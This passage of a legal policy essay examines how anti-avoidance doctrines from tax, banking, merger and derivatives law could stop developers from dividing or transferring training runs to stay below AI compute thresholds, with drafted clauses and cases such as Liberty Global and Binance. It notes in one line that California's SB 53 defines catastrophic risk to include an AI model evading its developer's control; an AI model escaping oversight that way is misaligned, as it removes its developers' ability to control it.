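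Judge Eid dissented. In her view the doctrine helps courts interpret particular words, so it is relevant only if the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or motive. A "loss" must be a real loss, and a "reorganization", as in Gregory's case, must really reorganise something. But owners can choose when to sell a company, and taxpayers routinely sell shares in December to claim a loss. She also pointed out that the government would have taxed the step 3 earnings if Liberty Global's subsidiary had sold on December 31, so it could hardly call them artificial when the sale took place on December 28. She thought the majority had given the government a "blank check" to challenge transactions it disliked.

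Her point about timing is good, and the majority did not really answer it. Liberty Global made the majority's position easier through its admissions and by not arguing that Congress had wanted this result. The case is therefore poor evidence of how the effect and purpose requirements work when a company contests them.

### Patel and the meaning of "relevant"

The Tax Court had taken up relevance five months earlier, in *Patel v. Commissioner*. Judge Jones (2025) described how a Texas eye surgeon set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers paid no tax on premium income below a limit, initially $1.2 million a year. Over four years, his businesses paid the two insurers just over $4.5 million, although their policies from ordinary insurers cost between $68,000 and $106,000 a year and covered many of the same risks.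 His assistant once wrote to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive" (a captive is an insurer owned by its customers).

All the judges agreed that section 7701(o) requires a court to decide whether the doctrine is relevant before it considers effect and purpose, because otherwise the word "relevant" in the statute would be redundant. The court looked at the legislative history and earlier cases on captive insurance and found the doctrine relevant, according to the accounting firm EY's *Tax Court requires relevancy determination when applying economic substance doctrine* (2026). It then found that the arrangement failed the requirements of both effect and purpose. It did not offer a general test for relevance, according to Mondaq's *Economic Substance Back on the Docket*.

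The trial court in *Liberty Global* had ruled the opposite way in 2023, holding that the doctrine is relevant whenever a transaction lacks economic substance. The Tenth Circuit declined to choose, calling the issue "a red herring" because Project Soy was an abuse of the code on any view. Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026) warns that without a test for relevance, the decision creates risk for any tax planning that relies on applying detailed rules literally. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint in support of a rehearing.

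On August 17, 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, though three of its twelve judges voted for rehearing. Judge Eid dissented again, this time citing Patel, where the Tax Court had held that relevance "is not coextensive with the two-part test". The usual deadline for petitioning the Supreme Court passed in mid-November, though the Court can extend it, and no petition seems to have been publicly reported.

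The disagreement matters most for routine transactions that save tax and do little else. Once a court has found the doctrine relevant to a type of deal, later taxpayers may not contest its relevance. Federal Tax Procedure reports that in *Kadau*, a second captive insurance case decided in 2026, the taxpayers accepted that the doctrine was relevant because they too had formed a small captive.

### Replacing "tax effects" with "regulatory effects"

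A drafter can turn section 7701(o) into an AI clause by changing what the court leaves out of account. It might read:

> A division of a model's training, or a transfer of a partly trained model, has substance only if, apart from its effects under this Act and similar laws, (a) it meaningfully changes who controls the training or the finished model, and (b) the person who makes it has a substantial purpose for it. If it lacks substance, this Act applies as if the person who directed the training had carried out all of it.

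This draft omits the word "relevant". An American tax judge can decide what is relevant from cases going back to *Gregory*, but a judge applying a new AI statute would have no such precedents. The draft's opening words therefore name the arrangements it covers. These do not include stopping a run early, choosing a smaller model or using a more efficient method, and the statute could state expressly that developers remain free to do these things. After *Liberty Global*, it should also state that an exempt choice does not protect a larger arrangement that includes it.

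The draft also applies the test to the division of the training, because a court that tested the whole project would probably find that it passed. Building a powerful model has an obvious commercial purpose and changes the developer's position a great deal, however artificially the developer divides the work. In *Liberty Global* the court looked at all four steps to decide whether the doctrine applied, but the admissions that decided the case concerned only steps 1 to 3. A court applying the AI clause should likewise consider the whole sequence to understand what happened, then ask what dividing the training added.

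The phrase "and similar laws" serves the same function as the tax code's rule on state taxes. Without it, a developer in California could say that it divided a run to avoid New York's RAISE Act, and that this was a purpose apart from avoiding California's law. The tax code's rule on accounting benefits also has a counterpart here. A developer might say that the transfer pleased its investors or lowered its insurance premium, but this should not count as an independent purpose if investors and insurers were pleased only because the developer had escaped the statute.

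Judge Eid's approach would work better for AI thresholds than the majority's. Whether a company "trained" a model is a question about what really happened, so even on her view a court could ask whether a company that trained a model on paper did so in fact. The 10^26 threshold, however, is a fixed cutoff like the last day of the tax year, so her approach would leave alone a developer that really stopped at 9.9 × 10^25. Under the majority's test, a regulator could argue that the legislature never intended to exempt a developer that stopped just short. AI legislatures chose a number largely to provide certainty, and that argument would defeat much of that purpose.

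### A model that changes hands at 9 × 10^25 operations

Developer A has revenue of $2 billion a year. It trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stops, and transfers the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, to firm B. Firm B has revenue of $20 million and adds another 3 × 10^25 operations. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, although neither company performed that many. (A would have crossed the lower European threshold long before the transfer.)

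Before asking about anyone's purpose, a court would check whether the words of the statute already add the two parts together. California's SB 53 probably does this for the model, because its rule for adding stages together doesn't require one company to have carried out all of them. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. B can say that it used only 3 × 10^25 operations, and A can say that it used only 9 × 10^25. If both are right, California has a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court would probably resist such an odd result and count A's operations against B, but the drafter could settle the point with one sentence that treats an earlier developer's operations as the later developer's own. That sentence would apply to honest and dishonest transfers alike, so nobody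 would need to prove a purpose.

But counting the operations does not address the revenue threshold. B would become a frontier developer, though its revenue is too low to trigger the heavier duties, such as following a framework for catastrophic risk. A has enough revenue but no longer has the model. The test of effect and purpose can decide whether A should carry those duties.

In the sham case, A's lawyers form B a month before the transfer and put its shares in a friendly investor's name, so that B is not formally an affiliate. B pays a nominal price, rents A's chips and borrows A's engineers, who resume the run with the same data and settings. B then licenses the finished model exclusively to A. The transfer fails the effect requirement because the same people have built the same model on the same machines, and A controls what happens to it. It also fails the purpose requirement, since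 B has no reason to exist apart from the statute. The law would therefore apply as if A had performed all 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes A a large frontier developer.

The step transaction tests give the same result. If the licence obliged B to finish the run, there was a binding commitment. If A's planning documents describe a model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, A intended that result from the start. The checkpoint may also show that the steps depended on each other. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the parameters, towards the end of a run. A checkpoint saved before then tends to perform worse than a finished model, which suggests that A expected someone to continue the training. This is only weak evidence, because some developers save such checkpoints so that others can train them further.

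Now suppose B is an established medical software firm with its own investors. It pays a market price, trains the model further on clinical records that A has never seen, and sells it to hospitals under its own name. A keeps no control over the model and no share of the income. B bears the risk of failure, and the finished model is different from anything A would have built. A sold the model to raise money, and B bought it because it wanted a medical model. The sale meets both requirements, even if A stopped training at 9 × 10^25 with the compute threshold in mind. B is the developer, and because its revenue is low, it has only the lighter duties. If a legislature thinks those duties are too light for a model of this size, it should change the revenue threshold, since the sale is not a sham that a court could undo.

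Real disputes will mostly fall between these two. B might be a genuine start-up that runs on A's money and chips and sells part of its output to A. The effect requirement would then depend on who chose the data, who could delay the release, and who would lose money if the model failed, all of which a court can establish. Control over training and release should probably weigh most, since the statute's duties concern how a developer trains and releases a model.

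### Where the tax analogy weakens

AI law has no equivalent of the tax benefit, a dollar amount that can be compared with a transaction's expected profit. The nearest substitute is the cost of compliance, but it is too small next to the cost of a frontier training run to be a good measure. If a transfer made a $100 million run 1 per cent cheaper, the $1 million saving would be about twice the compliance cost that Yew and colleagues cited. Almost any arrangement with a small engineering advantage would therefore pass the test. The developer's other gains from escaping the statute probably matter more to it, but nobody can price them confidently.

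This is less damaging than it sounds, because the profit comparison was never very exact. *Economics and Economic Substance* quotes the tax scholars Daniel Shaviro and David Weisbach, who described such doctrines as "devices for roughly identifying a socially harmful set of transactions". An AI clause needs its own rough test. A court could ask whether the two companies would have made the same deal without the statute. It could also check whether A transfers models that are nowhere near the threshold as well, and whether B considered buying from anyone else.

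A plausible engineering reason is also easier to find than a plausible business reason was for Project Soy. A can say that B had cheaper chips, better data or engineers with rare experience, and any of these might be true. In tax cases, courts have often relied on careless records, and a large AI developer with good lawyers will keep better ones. Liberty Global's files described the mismatch it meant to exploit. The surgeon in Patel had a business plan for his insurer, but the court found that his advisers wrote it after he had decided to go ahead, and that nobody had checked what ordinary insurers would charge for the same policies.

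For this reason, an AI clause should depend more on effect than on purpose. A can easily write a memorandum citing the quality of B's engineers as a business purpose. To pass a strict effect requirement, A would have to give up control of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which a developer that only wanted to avoid the statute would not do. The purpose requirement would still catch some arrangements with a small real effect, but a regulator should not expect to win many cases on it alone.

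The burden of proof makes this more important. A taxpayer who claims a deduction generally has to show that it is entitled to one. An AI regulator, however, would normally have to prove that a company has duties the company denies having. The regulator would also start with less information, because the developer holds the training logs and emails.

The tax remedy also suits AI rules less well. When a tax scheme fails, the government can collect the unpaid tax with interest years later, which leaves it roughly where it would have been. But many duties under AI statutes apply before or during a model's release. If a court finds two years later that the transfer to B was a sham, it can order A to publish a safety framework, but by then A will have trained and released the model without one.

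## Choose between a general anti-avoidance rule and targeted ones

The clause drafted for developers A and B covers only the division or transfer of a training run. A legislature could go further with what tax lawyers call a general anti-avoidance rule, which would let the regulator cancel the advantage from any abusive arrangement. The legislature could also write targeted rules, each aimed at one technique. Most tax systems have both. The two approaches differ in what the regulator must prove and in how much doubt they create for honest developers.

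### How general rules are worded

Britain's rule, in the Finance Act 2013, has two stages. The tax authority, HMRC, must first show that it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of the arrangements. It must then show abuse, meaning that entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". To apply the rule, a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also find that nobody could reasonably defend it. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, and it confines the rule to extreme cases. Under the Act, the judge must consider the policy behind the tax provisions, any contrived or abnormal steps, and any intention to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Following an established practice that HMRC has accepted counts in the taxpayer's favour.

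Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, which member states had to apply from 2019, uses the same purpose wording but a different second stage. The tax advantage must defeat the object or purpose of the law, and the arrangement must not be genuine. Because an arrangement is non-genuine "to the extent that" it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality, a tax office can ignore the artificial part of a deal and leave the rest alone.

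Tax treaties have a similar problem with companies that route dividends through a country only because it has a favourable treaty. Many treaties now include a "principal purpose" test, which denies a benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement. The tax office has to produce evidence of that purpose. To keep the benefit, the taxpayer then has to establish that granting it accords with the treaty's object and purpose.

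Canada has had a general rule since 1988. It originally exempted any transaction carried out primarily for genuine purposes other than the tax benefit. Under amendments that became law in June 2024, the rule can now apply if the tax benefit was one of the main purposes. The government must still show that the transaction misused or abused the tax provisions, but a significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate that it did. The amendments also added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction.

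| Rule | Purpose required | What else decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013 | Main, or one of the main | Whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable |
| EU directive, Article 6 | Main, or one of the main | Whether it defeats the law's purpose and is not genuine |
| Treaty test | One of the principal | Whether the taxpayer shows that the benefit fits the treaty's purpose |
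| Canada, since 2024 | One of the main | Whether it misuses or abuses the provisions, with lack of substance as evidence |

The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Deans Knight* in 2023 under the older wording. It is the most useful of the tax cases for someone drafting AI rules, because the taxpayer had stayed within a clear legal limit. A failing drug company had about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law cancels most such losses when someone acquires control of a company, and for this purpose control ordinarily means enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board. An investment firm, Matco, stayed below that level. It bought a debenture convertible mostly into non-voting shares, and a contract gave it a say over nearly everything the company could do. Matco then found a new business to put into the company, and the business used the losses.

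The majority held that Matco had obtained the functional equivalent of control, and that this abused the rule. Justice Côté dissented, reasoning that Parliament had chosen a test based on voting shares for its certainty and that the majority had replaced it with a vaguer one after the event. The same objection would arise if a regulator used a general anti-avoidance rule against a developer that stayed below 10^26 operations. A court asked about "the object of the provision" would have to weigh covering capable models against the certainty of a numerical threshold.

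### "Sole", "main" and "one of the main"

The purpose words are easier to compare using one example. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue drops a plan to train one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and instead trains three with 4 × 10^25 each, for coding, science and everyday questions. Software called a router sends each customer's request to one of the three, and customers see a single product under one name. The developer's engineers estimated that using three models would cut the cost of answering requests by 20 per cent. Its lawyers pointed out in a memo that no model would cross the American threshold, so the company would not need a safety framework and could release the product two months sooner. The board recorded both reasons in its minutes, with the cost saving first.

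If the statute covers only arrangements whose *sole* purpose is to escape it, the developer wins, because a real saving of 20 per cent is another purpose. France has long had a tax rule of this kind, which applies to acts with no motive except reducing tax.

A *main* purpose test requires the court to rank the two reasons. The minutes favour the developer, but a company can easily write minutes that suit it. Two months of extra sales might be worth far more than the cheaper computing, or a competitor's release might make them worth very little. The abandoned plan for a single model is probably better evidence, since it shows what the company wanted before the lawyers wrote to it. A court could reasonably decide either way.

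Under *one of the main* purposes, the regulator wins this stage easily, because the board relied on the lawyers' memo. But a competent legal department will tell any developer near a threshold what follows from crossing it, and an honest board will read the advice. The wording is therefore so broad that the second stage has to separate abuse from ordinary planning. The developer would probably win the second stage, because other companies combine models for engineering reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, routed requests between a faster model and one that reasoned at length. A British judge would find it hard to conclude that nobody would regard such a design as reasonable.

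A broad purpose test is also harder to combine with heavy penalties. In 2013 the French parliament tried to change the test in its rule from a "sole" motive to a "main" one. The Constitutional Council struck the change down because the wording left the tax office too much discretion when penalties could reach 80 per cent of the tax. France later enacted a separate "main" motive rule without those automatic penalties.

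### The British advisory panel

HMRC normally has to refer a contested case to an independent advisory panel before using the general rule against the taxpayer. A senior HMRC official first sends the taxpayer a notice explaining why the arrangement looks abusive, and the taxpayer has 45 days to respond. Three members of the panel, which includes no HMRC staff, then read the papers and give an opinion on whether entering into the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. The opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account, along with HMRC guidance that the panel has approved.

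The panel makes the double reasonableness test more concrete. If experienced tax advisers call a scheme unreasonable, HMRC has good evidence that nobody could sensibly defend it, but if they disagree with each other, HMRC will struggle to show this. The panel also publishes its opinions without the taxpayers' names, so advisers can see what it considers unreasonable before they sell the next scheme.

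An AI panel could do the same for technical choices, which judges are poorly placed to assess. It might consist of two engineers and a lawyer, and consider whether a competent laboratory could reasonably have divided the work this way if the statute did not exist. Britain has thousands of tax advisers, but independent engineers would be hard to find, because only a handful of companies train models near the threshold and most people who know how have worked for one of them or own its shares. The panel would also have to work faster than the British one, because a developer may release its model within weeks. The regulator could apply the safety duties provisionally while the panel considers the case, and reserve penalties until it has reported.

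### Rules against a single technique

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act is the closest existing model for an AI clause against splitting, because it protects a numerical threshold for technology companies. The Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", such as the largest app stores and search engines. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has had at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The company must also have had, for the same three years, a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services, by contractual, technical or any other means, to circumvent these thresholds. If a company does so, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

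The purpose requirement may matter less here than it seems. In 2023 Apple argued that its Safari browser was three services, one each for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version met the user threshold. The Commission interpreted "service" to cover all three versions because people used Safari for the same purpose on every device. An anti-splitting clause with a purpose requirement could not have achieved this, because Apple had built Safari that way long before the Act and it would have been hard to accuse the company of splitting the browser to escape regulation.

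American banking law adds criminal penalties. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to "structure" transactions to evade that report, even if the money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and tried to pay $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1994 because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law within months, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the person meant to prevent the report.

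Authorities then enforced the ban against people who had ordinary reasons for small deposits. In 2013 the tax authorities seized more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer. His insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000, so he deposited his takings before they reached that amount. He got the money back after he sued. A Treasury inspector general found in 2017 that roughly nine in ten of the structuring seizures it sampled involved legally earned money, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. Deposits just under a threshold are weak evidence of purpose, and so is a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Banking regulations also have a simpler provision that needs no evidence of purpose. A bank must add together several cash deposits made in one day if it knows they are by or for the same person.

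American merger law has a wider rule. Companies must notify the government of certain large mergers and wait while it reviews them. Under a one-sentence regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or "other device" used to avoid these obligations and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Because the regulation covers every avoidance technique but applies only to this procedure, it has much of the flexibility of a general rule without making the rest of merger law less certain.

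Canon's purchase of Toshiba Medical Systems tested it. In March 2016 Toshiba, weakened by an accounting scandal, needed to show the money from the sale in its accounts by the end of the month, but merger reviews would take longer. Toshiba gave its medical subsidiary a new set of shares. A specially created company bought the voting shares for less than $1,000, while Canon paid the full price of $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to acquire the voting ones. Canon exercised the options in December, after regulators had cleared the deal, so on paper it had not controlled the company for the nine months since it paid.

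The Justice Department treated the two stages as one purchase under 801.90. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each, so no court ruled on the theory. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million the same month for the same conduct. European merger law has no equivalent of 801.90, and the Commission instead treated the two stages as linked because the first had helped bring about the change of control. An EU court upheld the fine in 2022. Canon and Toshiba avoided the waiting period, though not review altogether. A developer might value the same result if the law made it wait before releasing a model.

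### What AI laws and bills contain

The EU's AI Act mentions circumvention in recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles. The recital describes an EU company that hires a firm abroad to run a high-risk AI system and send back the results. To "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", it states that the Act should also cover foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is intended for use in the EU. Article 2 puts this into effect. Yew and colleagues argue that opportunities to escape the Act remain, though they note that some commentators read these provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by moving. Because the recital concerns location and refers to AI systems, it offers little help against a developer that divides training compute to keep a model below 10^25 operations.

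EU law also has an unwritten general rule against abuse. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company claimed export subsidies for starch products that it sent to Switzerland and brought straight back. The EU's highest court set two requirements for abuse: the outcome must defeat the purpose of the rules despite formal compliance, and the company must have created the conditions artificially to gain the advantage. The Commission could try this argument against a sham division of a training run. But courts have mostly used the principle to refuse benefits that somebody claimed, and they might hesitate to use it to impose duties that the Act's text does not.

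California came closest to a general rule in the vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and this would frustrate penalties or court orders. This provision would have protected the remedies, but it would not have helped decide whether a model was covered. SB 53, which replaced the bill, has no such provision. The word "evading" appears in its definition of catastrophic risk, where it refers to an AI model escaping its developer's control.

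The same usage appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its definitions contain no clause on splitting, but some of them make avoidance harder. Every month, the bill measures a developer's size by the revenue and AI spending of the developer and its affiliates together over the previous 36 months, so delaying a few sales until after New Year achieves little. It also counts spending regardless of how the company's accounts classify it.

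Other definitions in the July bill also leave room for avoidance. An "affiliate" is an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The compute count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification", but the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*. A developer that resumed the original training could argue that the extra compute falls outside all three categories. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the count as including the original run and any later substantial modification, which suggests that the sponsors meant something broader. A court might well interpret both definitions in a way that closes these gaps. But the regulator could not respond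 to avoidance by lowering the thresholds, because the bill allows it only to raise them.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two competing proposals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, a day after three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The comparison does not mention anti-evasion clauses, and neither does the announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which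 concentrates on safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. This is weak evidence that the bills lack such clauses, since summaries rarely mention them even when a bill has one.

These bills would make avoidance more valuable. Today a developer that stays below the American thresholds mainly avoids some paperwork and publicity. Under MONITOR it could avoid waiting for a licence. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would also let a federal office require companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". If the office capped compute per model, a developer could respond by training more models.

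### Three models behind one interface

The developer with the router has done something like that already. Training its three models took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but California's law counts compute model by model, and each took only 4 × 10^25. In Europe, each would be above the threshold. A court could find that the three were one model if the developer had trained them together as a single network and given the parts separate names, but it trained them separately.

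The product is probably weaker than the model it replaced. If Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate holds over this range, a single model with three times the compute would have about 15 per cent less prediction error than any one of the three. The developer may have honestly accepted a weaker product in return for cheaper answers, or it may have accepted one to escape the rule. If the rule copied the words "in order to circumvent" from Article 13, the regulator would have to prove which motive the developer had, using documents that the developer wrote.

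A better clause would have the regulator prove things that are visible from the training records and the product, and leave the developer to explain them:

> Two or more models count as one under the compute threshold if the same person, or persons acting together, (a) trained them under a common plan and (b) offers or uses them mainly as parts of a single system. Each training operation counts once. Models do not count as one if the developer shows that it would have trained them separately had this Act not applied.

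The developer meets both conditions, since it built the three models from one budget to replace a single planned model, and the router makes them a single system. It could still rely on the last sentence, and should win if the engineers proposed the three-model design before the lawyers wrote their memo, or if the company builds much smaller products the same way. It should lose if it dropped the single model a week after the memo arrived and produced the cost estimate later, and the law would then treat the combined system as a frontier model.

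The sentence about counting each operation once prevents shared training from being counted repeatedly. Suppose the three models began as copies of one base model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, and each then received another 1 × 10^25. Each model's own total is 4 × 10^25, but the developer performed only 6 × 10^25 operations altogether. Adding the three totals would give 12 × 10^25, counting the base model three times and putting the system over a threshold it never reached.

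An honest firm might also have three models of this size, such as a customer service assistant, a video generator and a speech translator, each general enough to count as a foundation model. Separate teams trained them in different years, and customers buy all three through one website with one account. A clause that referred only to "one interface" would make this firm a frontier developer. The draft would not, because the models were not trained under a common plan and are not parts of one system. If the firm later lets the assistant call the video generator when a customer asks for a clip, those two models become parts of one system, but they still were not trained under a common plan.

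Successive versions of one product are a harder case. A firm may train a new assistant every year under a long-term plan and keep the two older versions available to customers who depend on them. The draft should exempt this firm too, since each customer chooses one version and the older models contribute nothing to the newest one's answers. But the phrase "parts of a single system" is somewhat ambiguous, so the statute could add that models do not form a system merely because customers can choose between them.

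The draft exempts a developer from the duties under the compute threshold if it can prove an honest reason for its three models, however capable the combination is. A legislature could close this gap by deleting the last sentence of the clause, which would turn it into a plain counting rule like the one for cash deposits. The clause would then also cover developers that combine models only to make answers cheaper. That may be acceptable for publication and reporting duties, but a licensing law would make those developers wait for permission to release a product they never designed to avoid regulation.

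## Prohibit wilful evasion: the swaps rules of the US derivatives regulator

Under the clauses drafted so far, the main consequence for a company that tries and fails to escape a duty is that the duty applies to it. A legislature can also make the attempt an offence. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American markets in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), has had a rule of this kind since 2012. It used the rule against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2023, but not against the American banks that moved much of their trading beyond its reach in 2013 and 2014.

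### Why Congress asked for anti-evasion rules

A swap is a contract between two parties to exchange payments that depend on something uncertain, such as an interest rate. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable one, which protects the company if rates rise.

In 2000 Congress passed a law that kept regulators out of this market. The face value of derivatives on banks' books grew from $88 trillion in 1999 to $672 trillion in 2008, according to the Reuters article *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015). In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of trades made by its London office, and American taxpayers paid for a $182 billion bailout. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required traders to report their swaps, the most common types of swap to be traded on open electronic exchanges, and companies that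 dealt in swaps above a certain volume to register with the CFTC.

A swap consists only of promises, so lawyers can easily rewrite it as another kind of contract or have a foreign company sign it. Congress anticipated both. It told the CFTC to define "swap" and related terms to include "transactions and entities that have been structured to evade" the new rules. It also extended the rules to swaps business done abroad, but only where that business has a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce or breaks rules the CFTC writes to prevent evasion.

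### A definition and a prohibition

The CFTC adopted two rules in August 2012. The first, part of the definition of "swap" in 17 CFR 1.3, treats a transaction as a swap if someone has wilfully structured it to evade the Act's swap provisions. Neither its form, label nor written documentation is decisive.

In the release that accompanied the rules, the CFTC gave an example from currency trading. Companies must report a forward, in which they agree to exchange currencies at a later date, but not a spot transaction, which they settle almost at once. Suppose forwards in a currency normally settle four days after the trade, and two companies settle one faster to call it a spot transaction and avoid reporting it. The CFTC would treat the deal as a swap.

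A deal reclassified in this way also counts towards the volume above which a company must register as a dealer. The draft clause for developers A and B works similarly after a sham transfer.

The CFTC accepted that a transaction must still meet the statutory definition of a swap to fall under the rule. Congress excluded options on certificates of deposit from that definition, so the rule does not cover a company that designs such a product purely to evade the Act. The rule therefore applies mainly to mislabelled swaps, and an AI equivalent would not cover a developer that actually stayed below the threshold.

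The second rule, Regulation 1.6, makes it unlawful to conduct activities outside the United States, including "structuring entities", to wilfully evade or attempt to evade the swap provisions. The CFTC can seek penalties for a breach, and the foreign activity becomes subject to the provisions the company was trying to evade.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates swaps on individual shares and bonds, could have written similar rules but chose not to. Congress had classed those swaps as securities, so the SEC's existing rules, including those against fraud and manipulation, already applied to them. An anti-evasion rule is less necessary when the basic law is already broad.

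### Evasion and legitimate business purpose

Both CFTC rules apply only to wilful evasion, which the CFTC interprets as evading intentionally or with reckless disregard. To decide whether a company acted wilfully, the CFTC looks at why it chose a particular structure. A company whose only motive was a legitimate business purpose has not evaded the rules, but one for which evasion was "a purpose" may have.

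Industry groups pointed out that companies rarely structure a deal for only one reason, so a promise to spare those with a *sole* business purpose would reassure almost nobody. The CFTC partly agreed. It expected any sensible company to consider the cost of regulation, and said that even wanting to avoid that cost would not prove that a company lacked a legitimate purpose. For mixed motives, it said only that it would consider all the facts and circumstances. Companies therefore cannot tell where its test falls between the "sole purpose" and "one of the main purposes" wording of the tax rules.

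Deceit counts as evidence of evasion, but the CFTC does not have to prove deceit. The agency borrowed the idea from an Internal Revenue Service manual, which compares two partnerships. In the first, a business owner lowers the tax bill by genuinely dividing the income among several partners, which is avoidance. In the second, the partners secretly return their shares of the income to the owner, which is attempted evasion. A training subsidiary that hands its model and all the income back to its parent under an undisclosed contract is like the second partnership.

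Some companies asked for a clear test or more examples. The CFTC refused to draw a bright line because it might give wrongdoers "a roadmap". It did settle some questions in advance:

- A contract that qualifies as a forward for physical goods is not evasive, even though some forwards do much the same job as a swap.
- A product that a registered exchange has certified to the CFTC is not evasive either. If the certification is false, the exchange is responsible, and its customers are not.
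- If one party tricks the other into an evasive deal, only the first faces sanctions. In the currency example, a company might give its counterparty an invented reason for settling early.

The worry that published examples would give evaders a roadmap is less convincing for AI. The few developers that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford lawyers who will find the gaps without examples. Published examples would mostly help smaller firms that want to know whether their plans might count as evasion.

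### The Binance case

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, began offering derivatives in 2019 without registering with the CFTC. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, ran it through dozens of companies in several countries and maintained that it had no headquarters. In March 2023, the CFTC sued Zhao, three Binance companies and the former compliance chief, Samuel Lim (CFTC, 2023). CFTC Commissioner Kristin Johnson (2023) described the case as the first in which the agency charged a violation of Regulation 1.6.

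In June 2019 Binance announced in its terms of use that it could not serve "any U.S. person". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) records that seven months later, monthly reports to Zhao showed about 20 per cent of Binance's customers were still in the United States. According to the order, anyone who logged in from an American internet address saw a window asking them to confirm that they were not American, which they could dismiss with one click. It also says that Binance published a guide to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and hinted that readers might use one to reach sites their country restricted.

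By October 2020 Binance had a written policy, called "VIP Handling", under which staff helped big American traders open "new" accounts, some in the names of newly formed foreign shell companies. Staff moved the traders' bonuses and withdrawal limits to these accounts, so only the name on the account changed for the trader.

The evidence of intent came largely from Binance's own people. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson in Support of the CFTC Complaint* (Johnson, 2023), Zhao told an internal meeting that the business used many companies to "keep countries clean" of violations by "not landing .com anywhere". Lim predicted the consequences of soliciting Americans: "CFTC = civil case = pay a fine and settle". The court also found that Zhao had staff replace "U.S." with "UNKWN" in parts of a customer database, and that employees discussed American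 customers on apps that automatically deleted messages.

The CFTC's *Binance and Its CEO, Changpeng Zhao, Agree to Pay $2.85 Billion* (2023) describes the settlement. Binance gave up $1.35 billion, roughly what it had earned in fees from American customers, and agreed to a penalty of the same size. Zhao agreed to pay $150 million. Lim settled separately for $1.5 million, and the CFTC (2023) said the proposed order found that he had violated Regulation 1.6 himself. The $2.85 billion total overstates what the CFTC's case added, because Binance could subtract money it forfeited in a parallel criminal case and up to $500 million in penalties it paid to other agencies. The case may have added as little as $1 billion to what Binance and Zhao paid.

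The case is also a limited test of the rule. Apart from facts they had admitted to other agencies, Binance and Zhao neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no judge had to decide a contested argument about what "evade" means. Evasion was also only the last of seven counts, and the other six concerned matters such as operating an unregistered exchange and failing to check customers' identities. Johnson noted that the first of them does not require proof of intent. Because Binance had American customers, it would have been liable even without Regulation 1.6. The rule probably mattered mainly because it let the CFTC treat the company structure and the coaching of customers as offences in themselves, and hold Lim directly responsible for his part.

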